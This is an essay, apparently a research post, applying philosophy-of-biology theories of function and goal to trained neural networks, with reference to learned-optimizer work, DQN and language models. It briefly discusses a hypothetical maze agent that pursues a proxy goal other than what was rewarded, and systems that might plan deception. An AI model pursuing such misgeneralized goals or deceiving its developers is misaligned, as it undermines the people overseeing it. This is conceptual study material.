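# What makes a trained network goal-directed rather than merely selected

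## Being selected for an effect and pursuing it

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers choose a measure of success, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network scores well on it. Every trained network has therefore been selected for something, such as labelling pictures correctly or winning a game, but this leaves open whether the network itself pursues anything. The question matters for AI safety because a network that pursues an outcome may keep doing so in situations its developers never foresaw, and the outcome may not be the one they intended. Philosophers of biology have long worked on a similar problem, because natural selection also produces things that serve a purpose, and only some of them can sensibly be said to have goals.

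*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is *optimized to do* from what, if anything, it *optimizes for*. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. According to the paper, image-classifying networks are generally like the cap in this respect. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the most promising would itself be an optimizer, meaning a system that searches among options for those that score high on an objective it represents.

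Hubinger and colleagues draw the same contrast among living things. In their account, plants follow rules of thumb that evolution has already selected. Humans also plan, so they can build computers, which nothing in their evolutionary past prepared them for, or decide not to have children, even though this lowers their reproductive fitness. They offer this only as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

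### What training does, and what it leaves behind

Most training works by gradient descent. The developers define a loss, a number that is high when the network performs badly. For each weight, the procedure calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If w stands for the weights, L(w) for the loss and η for the size of the step, each update is

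w ← w − η∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the loss with respect to every weight. Training repeats this step a great many times.

In supervised learning, developers supply the correct output for each training example. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. The training procedure then compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label a little more likely next time. The network's output does not affect which picture comes next.

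In reinforcement learning, the network computes a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The agent's actions affect what it observes next, and its feedback is a reward, a number that rates how things are going without naming the correct action. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, with changes in the game score as its reward. A move in such a game may earn no points and still be the only way to reach a place where points are available, so a system that chose moves only for their immediate reward would play badly.

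DQN handles this with a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it shifts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If an action leads to a state with good prospects, the estimate for that action rises, and then so does the estimate for the action before it. Over many games, a reward comes to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier actions in the sequence that led to it.

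Butlin relies heavily on the distinction between the two methods. Rothschild (2026) gives a reason not to draw it too sharply. In *The New Associationism*, he argues that supervised learning from evaluative feedback underlies systems from language models to game-playing agents, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. Many language models are also trained with both methods. They first learn to predict the next word of existing texts, where the text supplies the right answer, and developers then refine them by reinforcement learning, for instance on human ratings of their replies.

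The loss or reward is part of the training set-up, which uses it to calculate changes to the weights. Once those changes stop, the developers could delete it without altering any output. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, whatever the training objective, a trained network's behaviour depends on its own workings and no longer on the objective that shaped them. Those workings may include some representation of the objective; for example, DQN's weights encode estimates of future score. But gradient descent doesn't require this, since it adjusts the weights to improve performance on the training cases, however the network achieves it.

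An experiment in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) tested whether a network's training task can be identified from its weights. The researchers trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and non-linear versions of this classifier failed. The researchers explain that many different weight settings can perform the same task, so the weights don't reliably indicate which task a network was trained on. They conclude that most pairs of goals cannot be told apart this way, which is more than the experiment supports. Few people would say that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal, and a classifier that fails on raw weights might succeed on a network's activations. The result is still evidence against the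 assumption that anyone with the weights can simply look up what the training was for.

### Function and goal

Philosophers of biology distinguish functions from goals, though everyday talk of "purpose" blurs the two. A function is what a part or trait is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. A goal is the outcome towards which a whole system directs its behaviour. Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Goals attach to behaviour and, through it, to the animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, we can also call that the swallow's goal. Butlin applies the distinction to machines. AlexNet has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal, much as a heart pumps blood without being an agent.

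When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two often look like the same thing. Okasha remarks that if a bird dances to attract mates, it makes practically no difference whether we call attracting them the function of the dance or its goal. The standard case against equating the two comes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, and that experiments with artificial lights can establish this. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, which it does because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

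Okasha accepts the point but corrects the biology. Light is the main cue for the movement, but natural selection probably favoured the movement because it helps the animals avoid predators. Oxygen is unlikely to have been the reason. Recent fieldwork fits this correction. In *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton*, Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026) lowered a camera through a German lake 70 times over four sampling dates, two near new moon and two near full moon. The animals stayed deeper by day than by night, and the large ones, which fish can see most easily, moved deeper again as a full moon rose. Oxygen was adequate at every depth, so the animals had no need to travel for it. The study did not measure predation directly, so the link to fish is inferred from which animals moved and when.

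Wright's description of the goal, "keep the light constant", is also at best an approximation to what some migrating animals do under some conditions. *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, a study of marine life, reports that migrating animals commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches a certain threshold, and that they respond quickly even to passing clouds. But the water flea *Daphnia* swims towards visible light and, according to *Size-structured risk assessments govern Daphnia migration*, stays near the surface, where food is most plentiful, unless fish or ultraviolet radiation threaten it. In the German lake, the smallest animals moved up into warmer and brighter water on moonlit nights, perhaps because their larger competitors had left.

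The example still shows that what the movement tracks and what it is for are separate questions, which may have different answers. We can investigate what it tracks by changing the light, the temperature or the food and watching the living animal. Its function, as usually understood, depends on which of its effects helped the animal's ancestors to survive.

It is less clear how far a behaviour's function and goal can diverge. Okasha argues that the function cannot just be a later consequence of the goal. If reaching the goal leads to some benefit, then reaching it is itself beneficial and may as well be called the function. For the two to differ, the benefit has to be a correlate of the goal, something that usually accompanies it without resulting from it. He treats the plankton as such a case, though the fit is imperfect. Dim water protects the animals because fish that hunt by sight cannot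 see them there, so their safety looks like a consequence of reaching the dark.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that shows more clearly the difference between being selected for an effect and pursuing it. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes and reward it for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors earns exactly the same reward as one that heads for red things, and training cannot select between them. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may head for either the door or the red objects. Redness was correlated with doors during training but does not cause them to be there. An agent that goes to the red objects is competently pursuing something other than what earned the reward.

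### Three accounts

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes it true that a thing has a function or a goal. Three families of these accounts translate readily into tests for a trained network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026) covers all three.

According to the etiological account, what a thing is for depends on which of its past effects explain why it exists or why some process kept it. Hearts are for pumping, not for making a thumping sound, because pumping helped creatures with hearts survive and reproduce. Wright gave the account its best-known general formula, and many later versions tie it to natural selection. In a network, what an arrangement of weights is for would depend on which of its effects led training to preserve it.

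On the cybernetic account, also called the system-property view, whether a system is goal-directed depends on its present organisation rather than its history. A system is goal-directed if its parts work together so that it reaches one outcome from many starting points or by many routes (plasticity) and returns to its course after a disturbance (persistence). Garson gives a stock example in *Function and Teleology*. The water content of human blood stays near 90 per cent because the muscles release more water into the blood when the level falls and the kidneys extract more when it rises. For a network, the corresponding test is whether it recovers when someone disturbs it.

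The dispositional account concerns what a system would do, or what a part would contribute, in circumstances that may never occur. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it gives the organism a propensity to survive better in its natural habitat, whether or not the organism is there now. For the network in the maze, the question is where the agent would go if the door were blue, even if no one ever builds such a maze.

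These accounts began in two debates, one about functions and one about goal-directedness, which mid-twentieth-century philosophers often conducted side by side and readers still conflate. The cybernetic account began as a theory of goal-directed behaviour, in a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow that explained purpose through negative feedback. Bigelow and Pargetter's theory is about the functions of traits. The etiological account is also best known as a theory of functions, although Wright's 1976 book applied it to goals as well. Some theories connect the two debates. Garson describes a group of them that identify a part's function with its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it.

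Interest in goals later faded while the literature on functions grew. Okasha suggests that this happened partly because cybernetics declined and partly because biologists speak of functions every day and seldom of goals. Anyone who uses that literature to study networks is therefore working with theories built mostly for parts and traits, and a finding about a part does not transfer to the whole. In AlexNet, for example, a pattern of activity that occurs when the picture shows a panda can have a definite function, because training kept the connections that turn it into the right label, but the network as a whole pursues no goal.

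## What "this model contains an optimizer" can mean

AI safety researchers often ask whether a network pursues anything by asking whether it contains an optimizer, but they have no agreed definition of the word. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), lists the search for a definition among the field's core problems and remarks that people tend to think they know optimization when they see it. Hubinger and colleagues offered a definition for their own purposes but admitted that no general and precise one existed. The word is used in four ways, and the same machine can count as an optimizer under one and not under another.

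### Four readings

The narrowest reading uses the definition by Hubinger and colleagues given earlier, in which an optimizer searches among options for those that score high on an objective it represents. The options can be outputs, plans or policies. The system must contain the objective as a scoring rule U, compute something like U(a) for one option a after another, and use the scores to determine its output. Whether it does this is a fact about the algorithm it runs. Good results don't show that it does, since a system without any search can produce them too.

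A second reading concerns where things end up. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and does so again after a push. Flint also describes a program that calculates the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². The program keeps a current estimate x and repeatedly applies

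x ← x − η · 4x(x² − 2),

where η is again the size of the step. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such tampering. Flint says that any starting number will do, which is too generous: a negative estimate leads to −√2, and a very large one makes the steps overshoot. The basin is wide but has edges, as Flint says every basin does.

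In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three ways an opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent would trace the effects of each input through the circuits. From the design stance, he would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part worked properly. If the machine is too complicated for either, he can take the *intentional stance*, crediting it with information and goals and expecting it to make the most rational move given them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively. Dennett argued that anyone may decline to take the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. Later researchers have built a formal measure of goal-directedness on this idea.

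Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argues that "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. *Selection*, such as gradient descent, generates options, gets feedback on each and tries again, and only its final output counts. *Control* acts once, along a single path. A heat-seeking missile has to steer by what its sensors detect in flight, and each decision affects which courses remain open. It can't fly several courses and keep the best one. Demski found the boundary hard to draw precisely. He classes a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds as control because every pull wins or loses real money, even though the gambler can go back to any machine at any time, which resembles selection.

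### Four small cases

Daniel Filan's 2018 post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* made the bottle cap a standard test case. It argues against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap passes this test because water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, yet the cap is only a rigid object of the right shape. Filan's liver also passes as an optimizer of his bank balance, since without a liver he would earn nothing. His later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows from thought experiments about moral responsibility to describe the opposite failure. A real optimizer can fail the test if, for instance, a backup would have produced the same result in its absence.

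Three more cases show how the readings differ: a thermostat wired to a heater, a chess program that examines possible continuations before each move, and a lookup table that lists an optimal move for every position. In the table below, "convergence" stands for Flint's reading and "prediction" for Dennett's.

| Case | Search | Convergence | Prediction | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
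| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, together with heater and room | Barely | Control |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | Control, with selection inside |
| Lookup table of optimal moves | No | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | Control |

All four readings reject the bottle cap, for different reasons. One requires search, and the cap runs none. Flint points out that the cap only keeps water where it already is, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Demski says a cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. Dennett's reason comes from a similar case, the lectern at which he was speaking. One could predict that the lectern will stay put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilized world and believes it is already there. The prediction is correct, but everyone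 already knew the lectern would not move, and the speaker chose the desire to fit. Hubinger and colleagues describe another form of the same trick, in which any object perfectly maximizes an objective that awards 1 for doing whatever the object does.

One reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including some in which people were trying to remove it. Flint treats such differences as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley reaches the bottom unless something blocks its path, but if a capable robot is looking after it, the ball gets past the barrier too.

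The different readings of the phrase begin to give different answers for a thermostat. It usually represents its target temperature, but it never compares options, because a fixed rule switches the heater on when the room gets too cold. The room still returns to the set temperature after someone opens a window. Dennett grants the thermostat a handful of beliefs and desires but calls it a degenerate case. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter standard, that a goal should unite facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. An animal's goal of getting food does this, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. A thermostat does poorly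 by this standard, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

The chess program satisfies every reading. It is a controller because each move in a game counts and it cannot take a move back. It also performs selection, because it compares many continuations before moving. Flint's definition applies to the program together with the board and the opponent, because play tends towards a win from many positions despite the opponent's efforts. Against a stronger opponent, the program searches just as hard but play no longer tends towards a win, so Flint's definition no longer applies.

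Definitions of an optimizer disagree most sharply about the lookup table. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimizer. Any search that went into compiling the table ended before the table was used. Yet the table wins the same games as a perfect chess program, and an opponent can predict its moves equally well by assuming that it is trying to win. Filan objects to definitions that rely on such predictions, because anyone who has an algorithm's source code can calculate its behaviour without mentioning goals. Anyone who has the table can read off the next move. Dennett had answered a similar objection by imagining Martians who predict a stockbroker's order by tracking every particle in his body. He argued that they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that many other finger movements would have placed the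 same order. The table's play contains such a pattern too, even though its moves are easy to look up.

### Inside and outside

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes two kinds of honesty. Someone who usually says what is true is behaviourally honest, whatever the reason, but is mechanistically honest only if they care about the truth. The search reading is mechanistic in this sense, while the convergence and prediction readings are behavioural. Demski's notion of control is also behavioural, because it concerns how effective a controller is, not how it works.

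In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave two reasons for preferring a mechanistic definition of an optimizer. First, two networks may behave identically throughout training, although one searches for actions that serve an objective and the other relies on a collection of heuristics, and then behave very differently in new situations. Second, he wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer at all. Filan, the host, objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that it mostly selects on behaviour, but replied that when several networks would do equally well in training, which one emerges depends on the kinds of internal structure that gradient descent favours, such as simple ones. Estimating the chances of getting an optimizer therefore requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

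Good performance alone does not show that a network contains an optimizer. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* notes that for every finite environment, some finite lookup table comes arbitrarily close to the best possible strategy. Size can help rule out a lookup table. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out that even a maximally compressed table grows with the number of its entries, so with enough entries it becomes longer than a program that computes the answers. A network that plays well from far more positions than its weights could list is therefore not a plain table. It may still be a large set of heuristics, and only experiments that look for search inside networks can distinguish that from an optimizer.

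Demski doubts that search is the right criterion and thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before search appears. A guided missile can track its target and steer by fixed formulas without comparing options, and plants achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent representation of a target. A powerful controller without search would not explicitly plan a betrayal, so anyone worried about planned deception has good reason to ask about search. Such a controller could still be dangerous, because it might pursue a badly wrong outcome.

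The convergence reading has the opposite weakness, because it counts too many systems as optimizers. A critical reviewer writing beneath Flint's essay objects that it would group runaway global warming and infectious bacteria with AI systems, though these are very different risks. The reviewer proposes requiring learning, so that an agent must be able to steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. *Defining optimization* counts simple systems such as the ball as boring optimizers and uses "agents" for the interesting kind.

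### Which account each reading resembles

Flint's definition is close to the cybernetic account. Its wide basin corresponds to plasticity, and its recovery from perturbations corresponds to persistence. Demski's control also fits this account. The prediction reading is closer to the dispositional account, because ascribing a goal to a system lets us say what it would do in situations that may never arise. Search, like Demski's selection, has no exact counterpart among the three accounts. It concerns a system's present organisation, as the cybernetic account does, but it requires particular internal parts rather than success. A network that searched among plans using a badly wrong model of the world would still be an optimizer in this sense, even though it would seldom reach its target.

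None of the four readings mentions training history. Flint explicitly sets history aside in the case of a tree, arguing that natural selection may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive this tree to grow to its full height. Dennett wrote in 1971 that we treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of their origin. But he allowed that history can be evidence. If we landed on a distant planet and had reason to think natural selection had shaped its inhabitants, we could assume they were well designed for survival and make a fair guess at their goals.

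Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained and the other was assembled by a freak accident. If they run in the same surroundings, then on every reading of the claim, either both therefore contain an optimizer or neither does. On the etiological account, only the trained one would have functions.

### Choosing what to judge

For Hubinger and colleagues, a learned optimizer is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not the small agent hidden inside it that the word "contains" suggests. Flint draws the boundary wider. When a robot moves a vase, the optimizing system consists of the robot and the vase together. Flint argues that asking which part of a system does the optimizing often has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The readings therefore disagree partly because they apply to different objects.

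In this claim, "model" can refer to several things. The weights are a stored list of numbers, which may encode a search but do nothing until a computer runs them. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. It could include a search, but it ends before the network can observe any effect of its output, so a single pass cannot correct course in the outside world. An *episode* is a complete attempt at a task, such as one game, in which the network acts, receives new observations and acts again. The deployed system is broader still and includes any tools and memory its developers have attached.

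Whether a chess or Go program counts as an optimizer can depend on whether we judge the whole program or only its network. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with hard-coded tree search. The network rates positions and suggests promising moves, while an algorithm written by programmers explores the continuations and uses those ratings to choose a move. If an optimizer is a system that searches, the whole program is clearly one. The network, in a single pass, may only rate positions quickly and accurately. Training might also have produced a second search inside the network, but the program's design does not show whether it did.

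A language model raises the same issue without any hand-written search. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using one forward pass for each. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to reach another city. Over the episode, the model may write down several routes, look up their prices with a tool and pick the cheapest. If the written prices determine the choice, the episode contains a search among options scored by a represented objective, even if no single pass does.

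Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to matter in this way, because a system that can save and recall intermediate results has more time to complete its calculations. In 2019 they wrote that a network storing information from one episode to the next was completely hypothetical. Agents built on language models now do something similar when they save notes to a file and read them in a later session. The objective may then be in the notes or the user's instructions, where someone could remove it without changing the model's weights.

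The best unit for studying what training has put into a network is usually the network itself, with its weights fixed, running through whole episodes in a stated environment. An episode includes any text the network writes and reads back. Whole episodes give the network time to recover from a disturbance, and studying the network alone excludes search algorithms that programmers wrote by hand. Studying what a deployed system might do requires including its tools and memory, but a goal found in that larger system may not belong to the network.

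## Training history as the source of functions and goals

A network's past has no bearing on whether it contains an optimizer, on any of the usual readings of that phrase. On the etiological account of function, the past is what counts. Larry Wright gave the account a two-part formula in 1973. The function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

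Hearts are there because they pump blood, and they pump blood as a result of being there. The same is true of a habit that an animal keeps because it brings food.

Wright's formula also applies to things that have no function. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a leak in a gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who comes to repair the hose, so the leak persists because it releases gas, and the gas is released because the leak is there. By the formula, releasing gas is what the leak is for. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions a similar case, a small rock that stays in place on a river bed by holding up a larger rock.

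Later philosophers restricted the kind of history that counts. Karen Neander and others tied functions to natural selection, in what are known as selected-effects theories. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) requires a history of copying. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did. The leak has no function because it is not a copy of earlier leaks. For bodily organs, a history of copying amounts to natural selection, but Millikan's definition also covers words, tools and learned behaviour.

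One objection is that William Harvey identified the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published. Millikan replies that her definition describes what functions are, not what people have in mind when they use the word "function". It is like the chemists' discovery that water is H₂O, which revealed what people had been drinking all along. Neander, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers by analysing only the concept that the relevant scientists use.

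Selected-effects theories distinguish functions from lucky side effects. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) gives the example of his nose, which helps him breathe and also holds up his glasses. Only breathing explains why people have noses. Likewise, the connections that let AlexNet label pictures of pandas correctly also warm the computer chip, but that is not why training preserved them.

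The theories also leave room for malfunction. A thing gets its function from its history, so it can have a function that it is in no condition to perform. A defective can opener is still for opening cans, even if it will never open one. Likewise, if someone corrupts a few of AlexNet's weights and the network starts to label pandas as buses, the damaged connections are failing at their function. Paul Davies objected that these theories classify organs by what they are for, so a heart that cannot pump would not be a heart, let alone a malfunctioning one. This is less of a problem for networks, because an engineer can identify a weight by its position, whatever it does.

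### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent does not much resemble natural selection, which needs a population of variants, some of which leave more copies than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single network without trying out alternatives. Even if we regard each updated network as a slightly altered copy of the one before, every version has exactly one successor, however well or badly it performs, so no version out-reproduces another. Evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best members of a population of networks, are closer to natural selection, but developers seldom train large networks that way.

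Under Millikan's definition, a thing can have a *derived* function if a device with its own function produced it as a means of performing that function. A training procedure is a tool that people keep using because it makes networks that do their tasks well, so the weights it produces get a derived function from it, whether or not any selection took place.

But derived functions can be very unspecific. Shea makes this point about classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate one stimulus with another. The mechanism evolved to track useful patterns in general, and we can infer little from this about the function of any particular association. AlexNet as a whole gets a fairly definite function from its training procedure, because its developers chose the labels. But as with conditioning, the functions of the parts are less definite, and we can infer only that a connection deep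 inside the network is there to help lower the loss.

Garson drops the requirement of copying. In his theory, a trait's function is whatever activity led to its differential reproduction *or its differential retention* in a population. A trait need only have lasted longer than its rivals because of something it did. His main example is competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If experimenters cover one eye of a newborn kitten for a few months, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye, and they do not recover when the patch comes off. If both eyes are blind from birth, the cells stay connected to both, so disuse alone cannot explain the loss. The synapses that served the open eye must have driven out the others, and Garson says that they acquired the function of carrying visual information by doing so. He does not think new functions arise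 through Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when one cell often activates another, because that process involves no competition.

Gradient descent falls somewhere between these two cases. Unlike Hebb's rule, it changes a connection according to the effect on performance. Whether connections compete is harder to say, but there is some reason to think so. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct label. The slope of this loss with respect to the network's score for that label is

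p − 1.

Once one set of connections has brought p close to 1, this slope is close to 0, and so are the slopes for all the other labels. Training then does almost nothing more to strengthen a second set of connections that could have recognised the same pandas. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so connections that contribute nothing tend to fade. This resembles what happens to the kitten's synapses. But some useful connections may have grown without any rival, and under Garson's theory they would have no new function, even though training strengthened them for the same reason as the rest.

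Garson requires a population to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. The soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain, but nobody thinks the function of hardness is to resist erosion. He originally answered that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Critics then pointed to rocks that do grind one another down, in a rockfall or a rock tumbler. In a later article, Garson concedes that even requiring many such interactions does not exclude these cases, and that his theory needs a substantive revision. So we should be cautious about denying functions to parts of a network merely because they had no rivals.

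Shea's theory is easier to apply because it doesn't need a population. He thinks any single formula is likely to assign functions to leaks and river rocks, so he lists particular processes by which a behaviour can persist because of its results, including natural selection and learning from feedback. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, the function of the clapping is to make the parent smile, whatever its evolutionary background. Picking up a behaviour just by watching others does not count as learning from feedback, though the behaviour may have a function for other reasons. For the functions he uses to explain mental representation, Shea also requires that the system produce the outcome robustly.

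Reinforcement learning clearly fits this description, since actions that lead to reward become more likely. Supervised learning is less clear, because a correct label is a bit like a demonstration to imitate. But the label also works as feedback, because AlexNet first gives its own answer and the size of the correction depends on how far that answer was from the label. Butlin, who builds on Shea's view, counts both methods as sources of functions. That seems right, but having a function does not give either kind of network a goal.

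### Butlin's account of goals

Butlin argues that only a particular kind of learning gives a whole system a goal. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that behaviour is action when thought governs it. Dretske's theory sets three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
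3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, pecking in that state is rewarded, and the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with its surroundings and causes its behaviour, but it did not learn the connection. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter here more than evolution or design. Butlin answers that without a learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would be agents. He admits that this is not a full defence of the requirement, but he accepts the requirement for the sake of his argument.

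AlexNet satisfies all three conditions. A pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, it learned to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, and it learned this because of the correlation. Yet it pursues nothing, so Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. He proposes instead that something is an agent if and only if

1. it responds selectively to its inputs, at least partly because it has learned to, and
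2. the process behind those responses is sensitive to *instrumental value*. This means that the process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and that its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes.

AlexNet fails the second condition. Its answer does not affect which picture comes next, and even if it did, its training would not take that effect into account.

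The game-playing system DQN satisfies this condition because credit for a reward passes back to earlier actions. Butlin describes a two-step case, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors. Opening the left door earns 1 point and ends the game. Opening the right door earns nothing but leads to a second room, where pulling a lever earns 10 points and ends the game. All the agent's estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap between an estimate and its target.

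The first time the agent takes the right door, it gets no points and expects none in the second room, so its estimate for that door stays at 0. It then pulls the lever, gets 10 points, and raises its estimate for the lever to 5. The next time it takes the right door, the error is

0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5,

and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the left door can never exceed 1. After two games, the agent already favours the door that earns nothing, because of where it leads. If it keeps playing, its estimates for the lever and the right door approach 10 and 9.

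DQN stores such estimates in a network and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, as AlexNet's training does. But AlexNet's training target is a label for the current picture, while DQN's includes its own estimate for the next state, which its action helped bring about. Butlin's distinction therefore concerns the information that training uses, and the weights can be adjusted the same way in both cases.

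Butlin applies the test to several other methods. An algorithm passes if it learns a model of its environment and looks several moves ahead. So does one that only records how much reward followed each action, without representing where the action led. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally fails, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A planner also fails if programmers supplied its model of the environment, since it has learned nothing. But it may still search possible plans for the one that scores highest, which would make it an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. Concerns about systems that search for ways to achieve an objective would then apply to it too, whether or not it is an agent in Butlin's sense.

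Butlin intends his account of agents to cover goals as well. When feedback preserves a feature of a system, it can give that feature a function. The system as a whole has a goal only if its learning also tracks how its outputs lead to later feedback, because only then can we explain an output by its contribution to reward over an episode. A system trained by reinforcement keeps its goal after training stops, because the same learning still explains what it does. Butlin says he is not describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour differs from habitual behaviour in animals.

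By this standard, language models trained only to predict the next word have no goals. During this first stage of training, called pretraining, the model's guesses don't change the text it is given, so it can't learn to choose a word for the sake of what it could write afterwards. When the model later generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead could be useful, but its training never rewarded that.

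In the usual design, an error in predicting a later word also adjusts the network's calculations at earlier words, so pretraining can favour calculations that prepare for later words. Butlin accepts that a model might learn to look ahead at possible continuations, but denies that this would be agency if it served only to predict the next word. His claim covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that usually follows.

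### The supervised copy and the chance duplicate

Suppose developers record what a reinforcement-trained agent does in every state, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same, as in the common technique called distillation. Suppose also that the copy ends up with exactly the same weights as the original. Butlin holds that the original has a goal and the copy does not. The original learned each action because of what it led to, while the copy learned it because it was in the training data. The same procedure would have taught the copy pointless actions just as readily.

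He defends this reliance on history by comparing AlexNet with DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, so he thinks an account based on what happens at that moment would struggle to tell them apart. But the two have other present differences, since DQN's outputs affect its next inputs and its weights encode estimates of future reward. The perfect copy shares both features with the original.

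The copy may have a function on other historical theories, such as Millikan's. On her definition, a copy can inherit the original's function if it was made because the original worked, and the developers copied the agent's actions for that reason. Butlin could accept this and still deny that the copy has a goal. But then whether a network has a goal depends on whether its last round of learning was sensitive to consequences, or only an earlier one. It is hard to see why this should matter so much, when both networks behave as they do because that behaviour succeeded.

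The chance duplicate, a network whose weights match a trained network's by accident, has no such ancestry. Philosophers usually discuss a human version called Swampman, a perfect replica of a living person that appears by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Millikan likewise accepts that an accidental double's heart would not be for pumping blood. She compares it to fool's gold, which resembles gold enough to mislead people. In her view, a thing's present dispositions are reliable evidence that it has a purpose, as red litmus paper is evidence of acid, but they don't give it one.

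Shea argues for this conclusion by imagining two machines assembled by accident. One catches moving objects, while the other reliably reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. Suppose a further accident makes the catcher behave like the other machine. Shea argues that nothing about its present dispositions can settle whether it has gone wrong or is now succeeding at something else. If it had first learned to catch from feedback, missing would be a failure. This is a good argument for a historical account of malfunction, but it is less convincing about goals, since the accidental catcher follows the object and adjusts to its path from the start.

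Shea also points out that such a machine would soon acquire functions by learning from its surroundings. A network with fixed weights no longer learns, so its chance duplicate might run for years without acquiring any functions. But on Millikan's definition, an ordinary copy of the trained network's file would have functions immediately, even if every bit matched the duplicate's.

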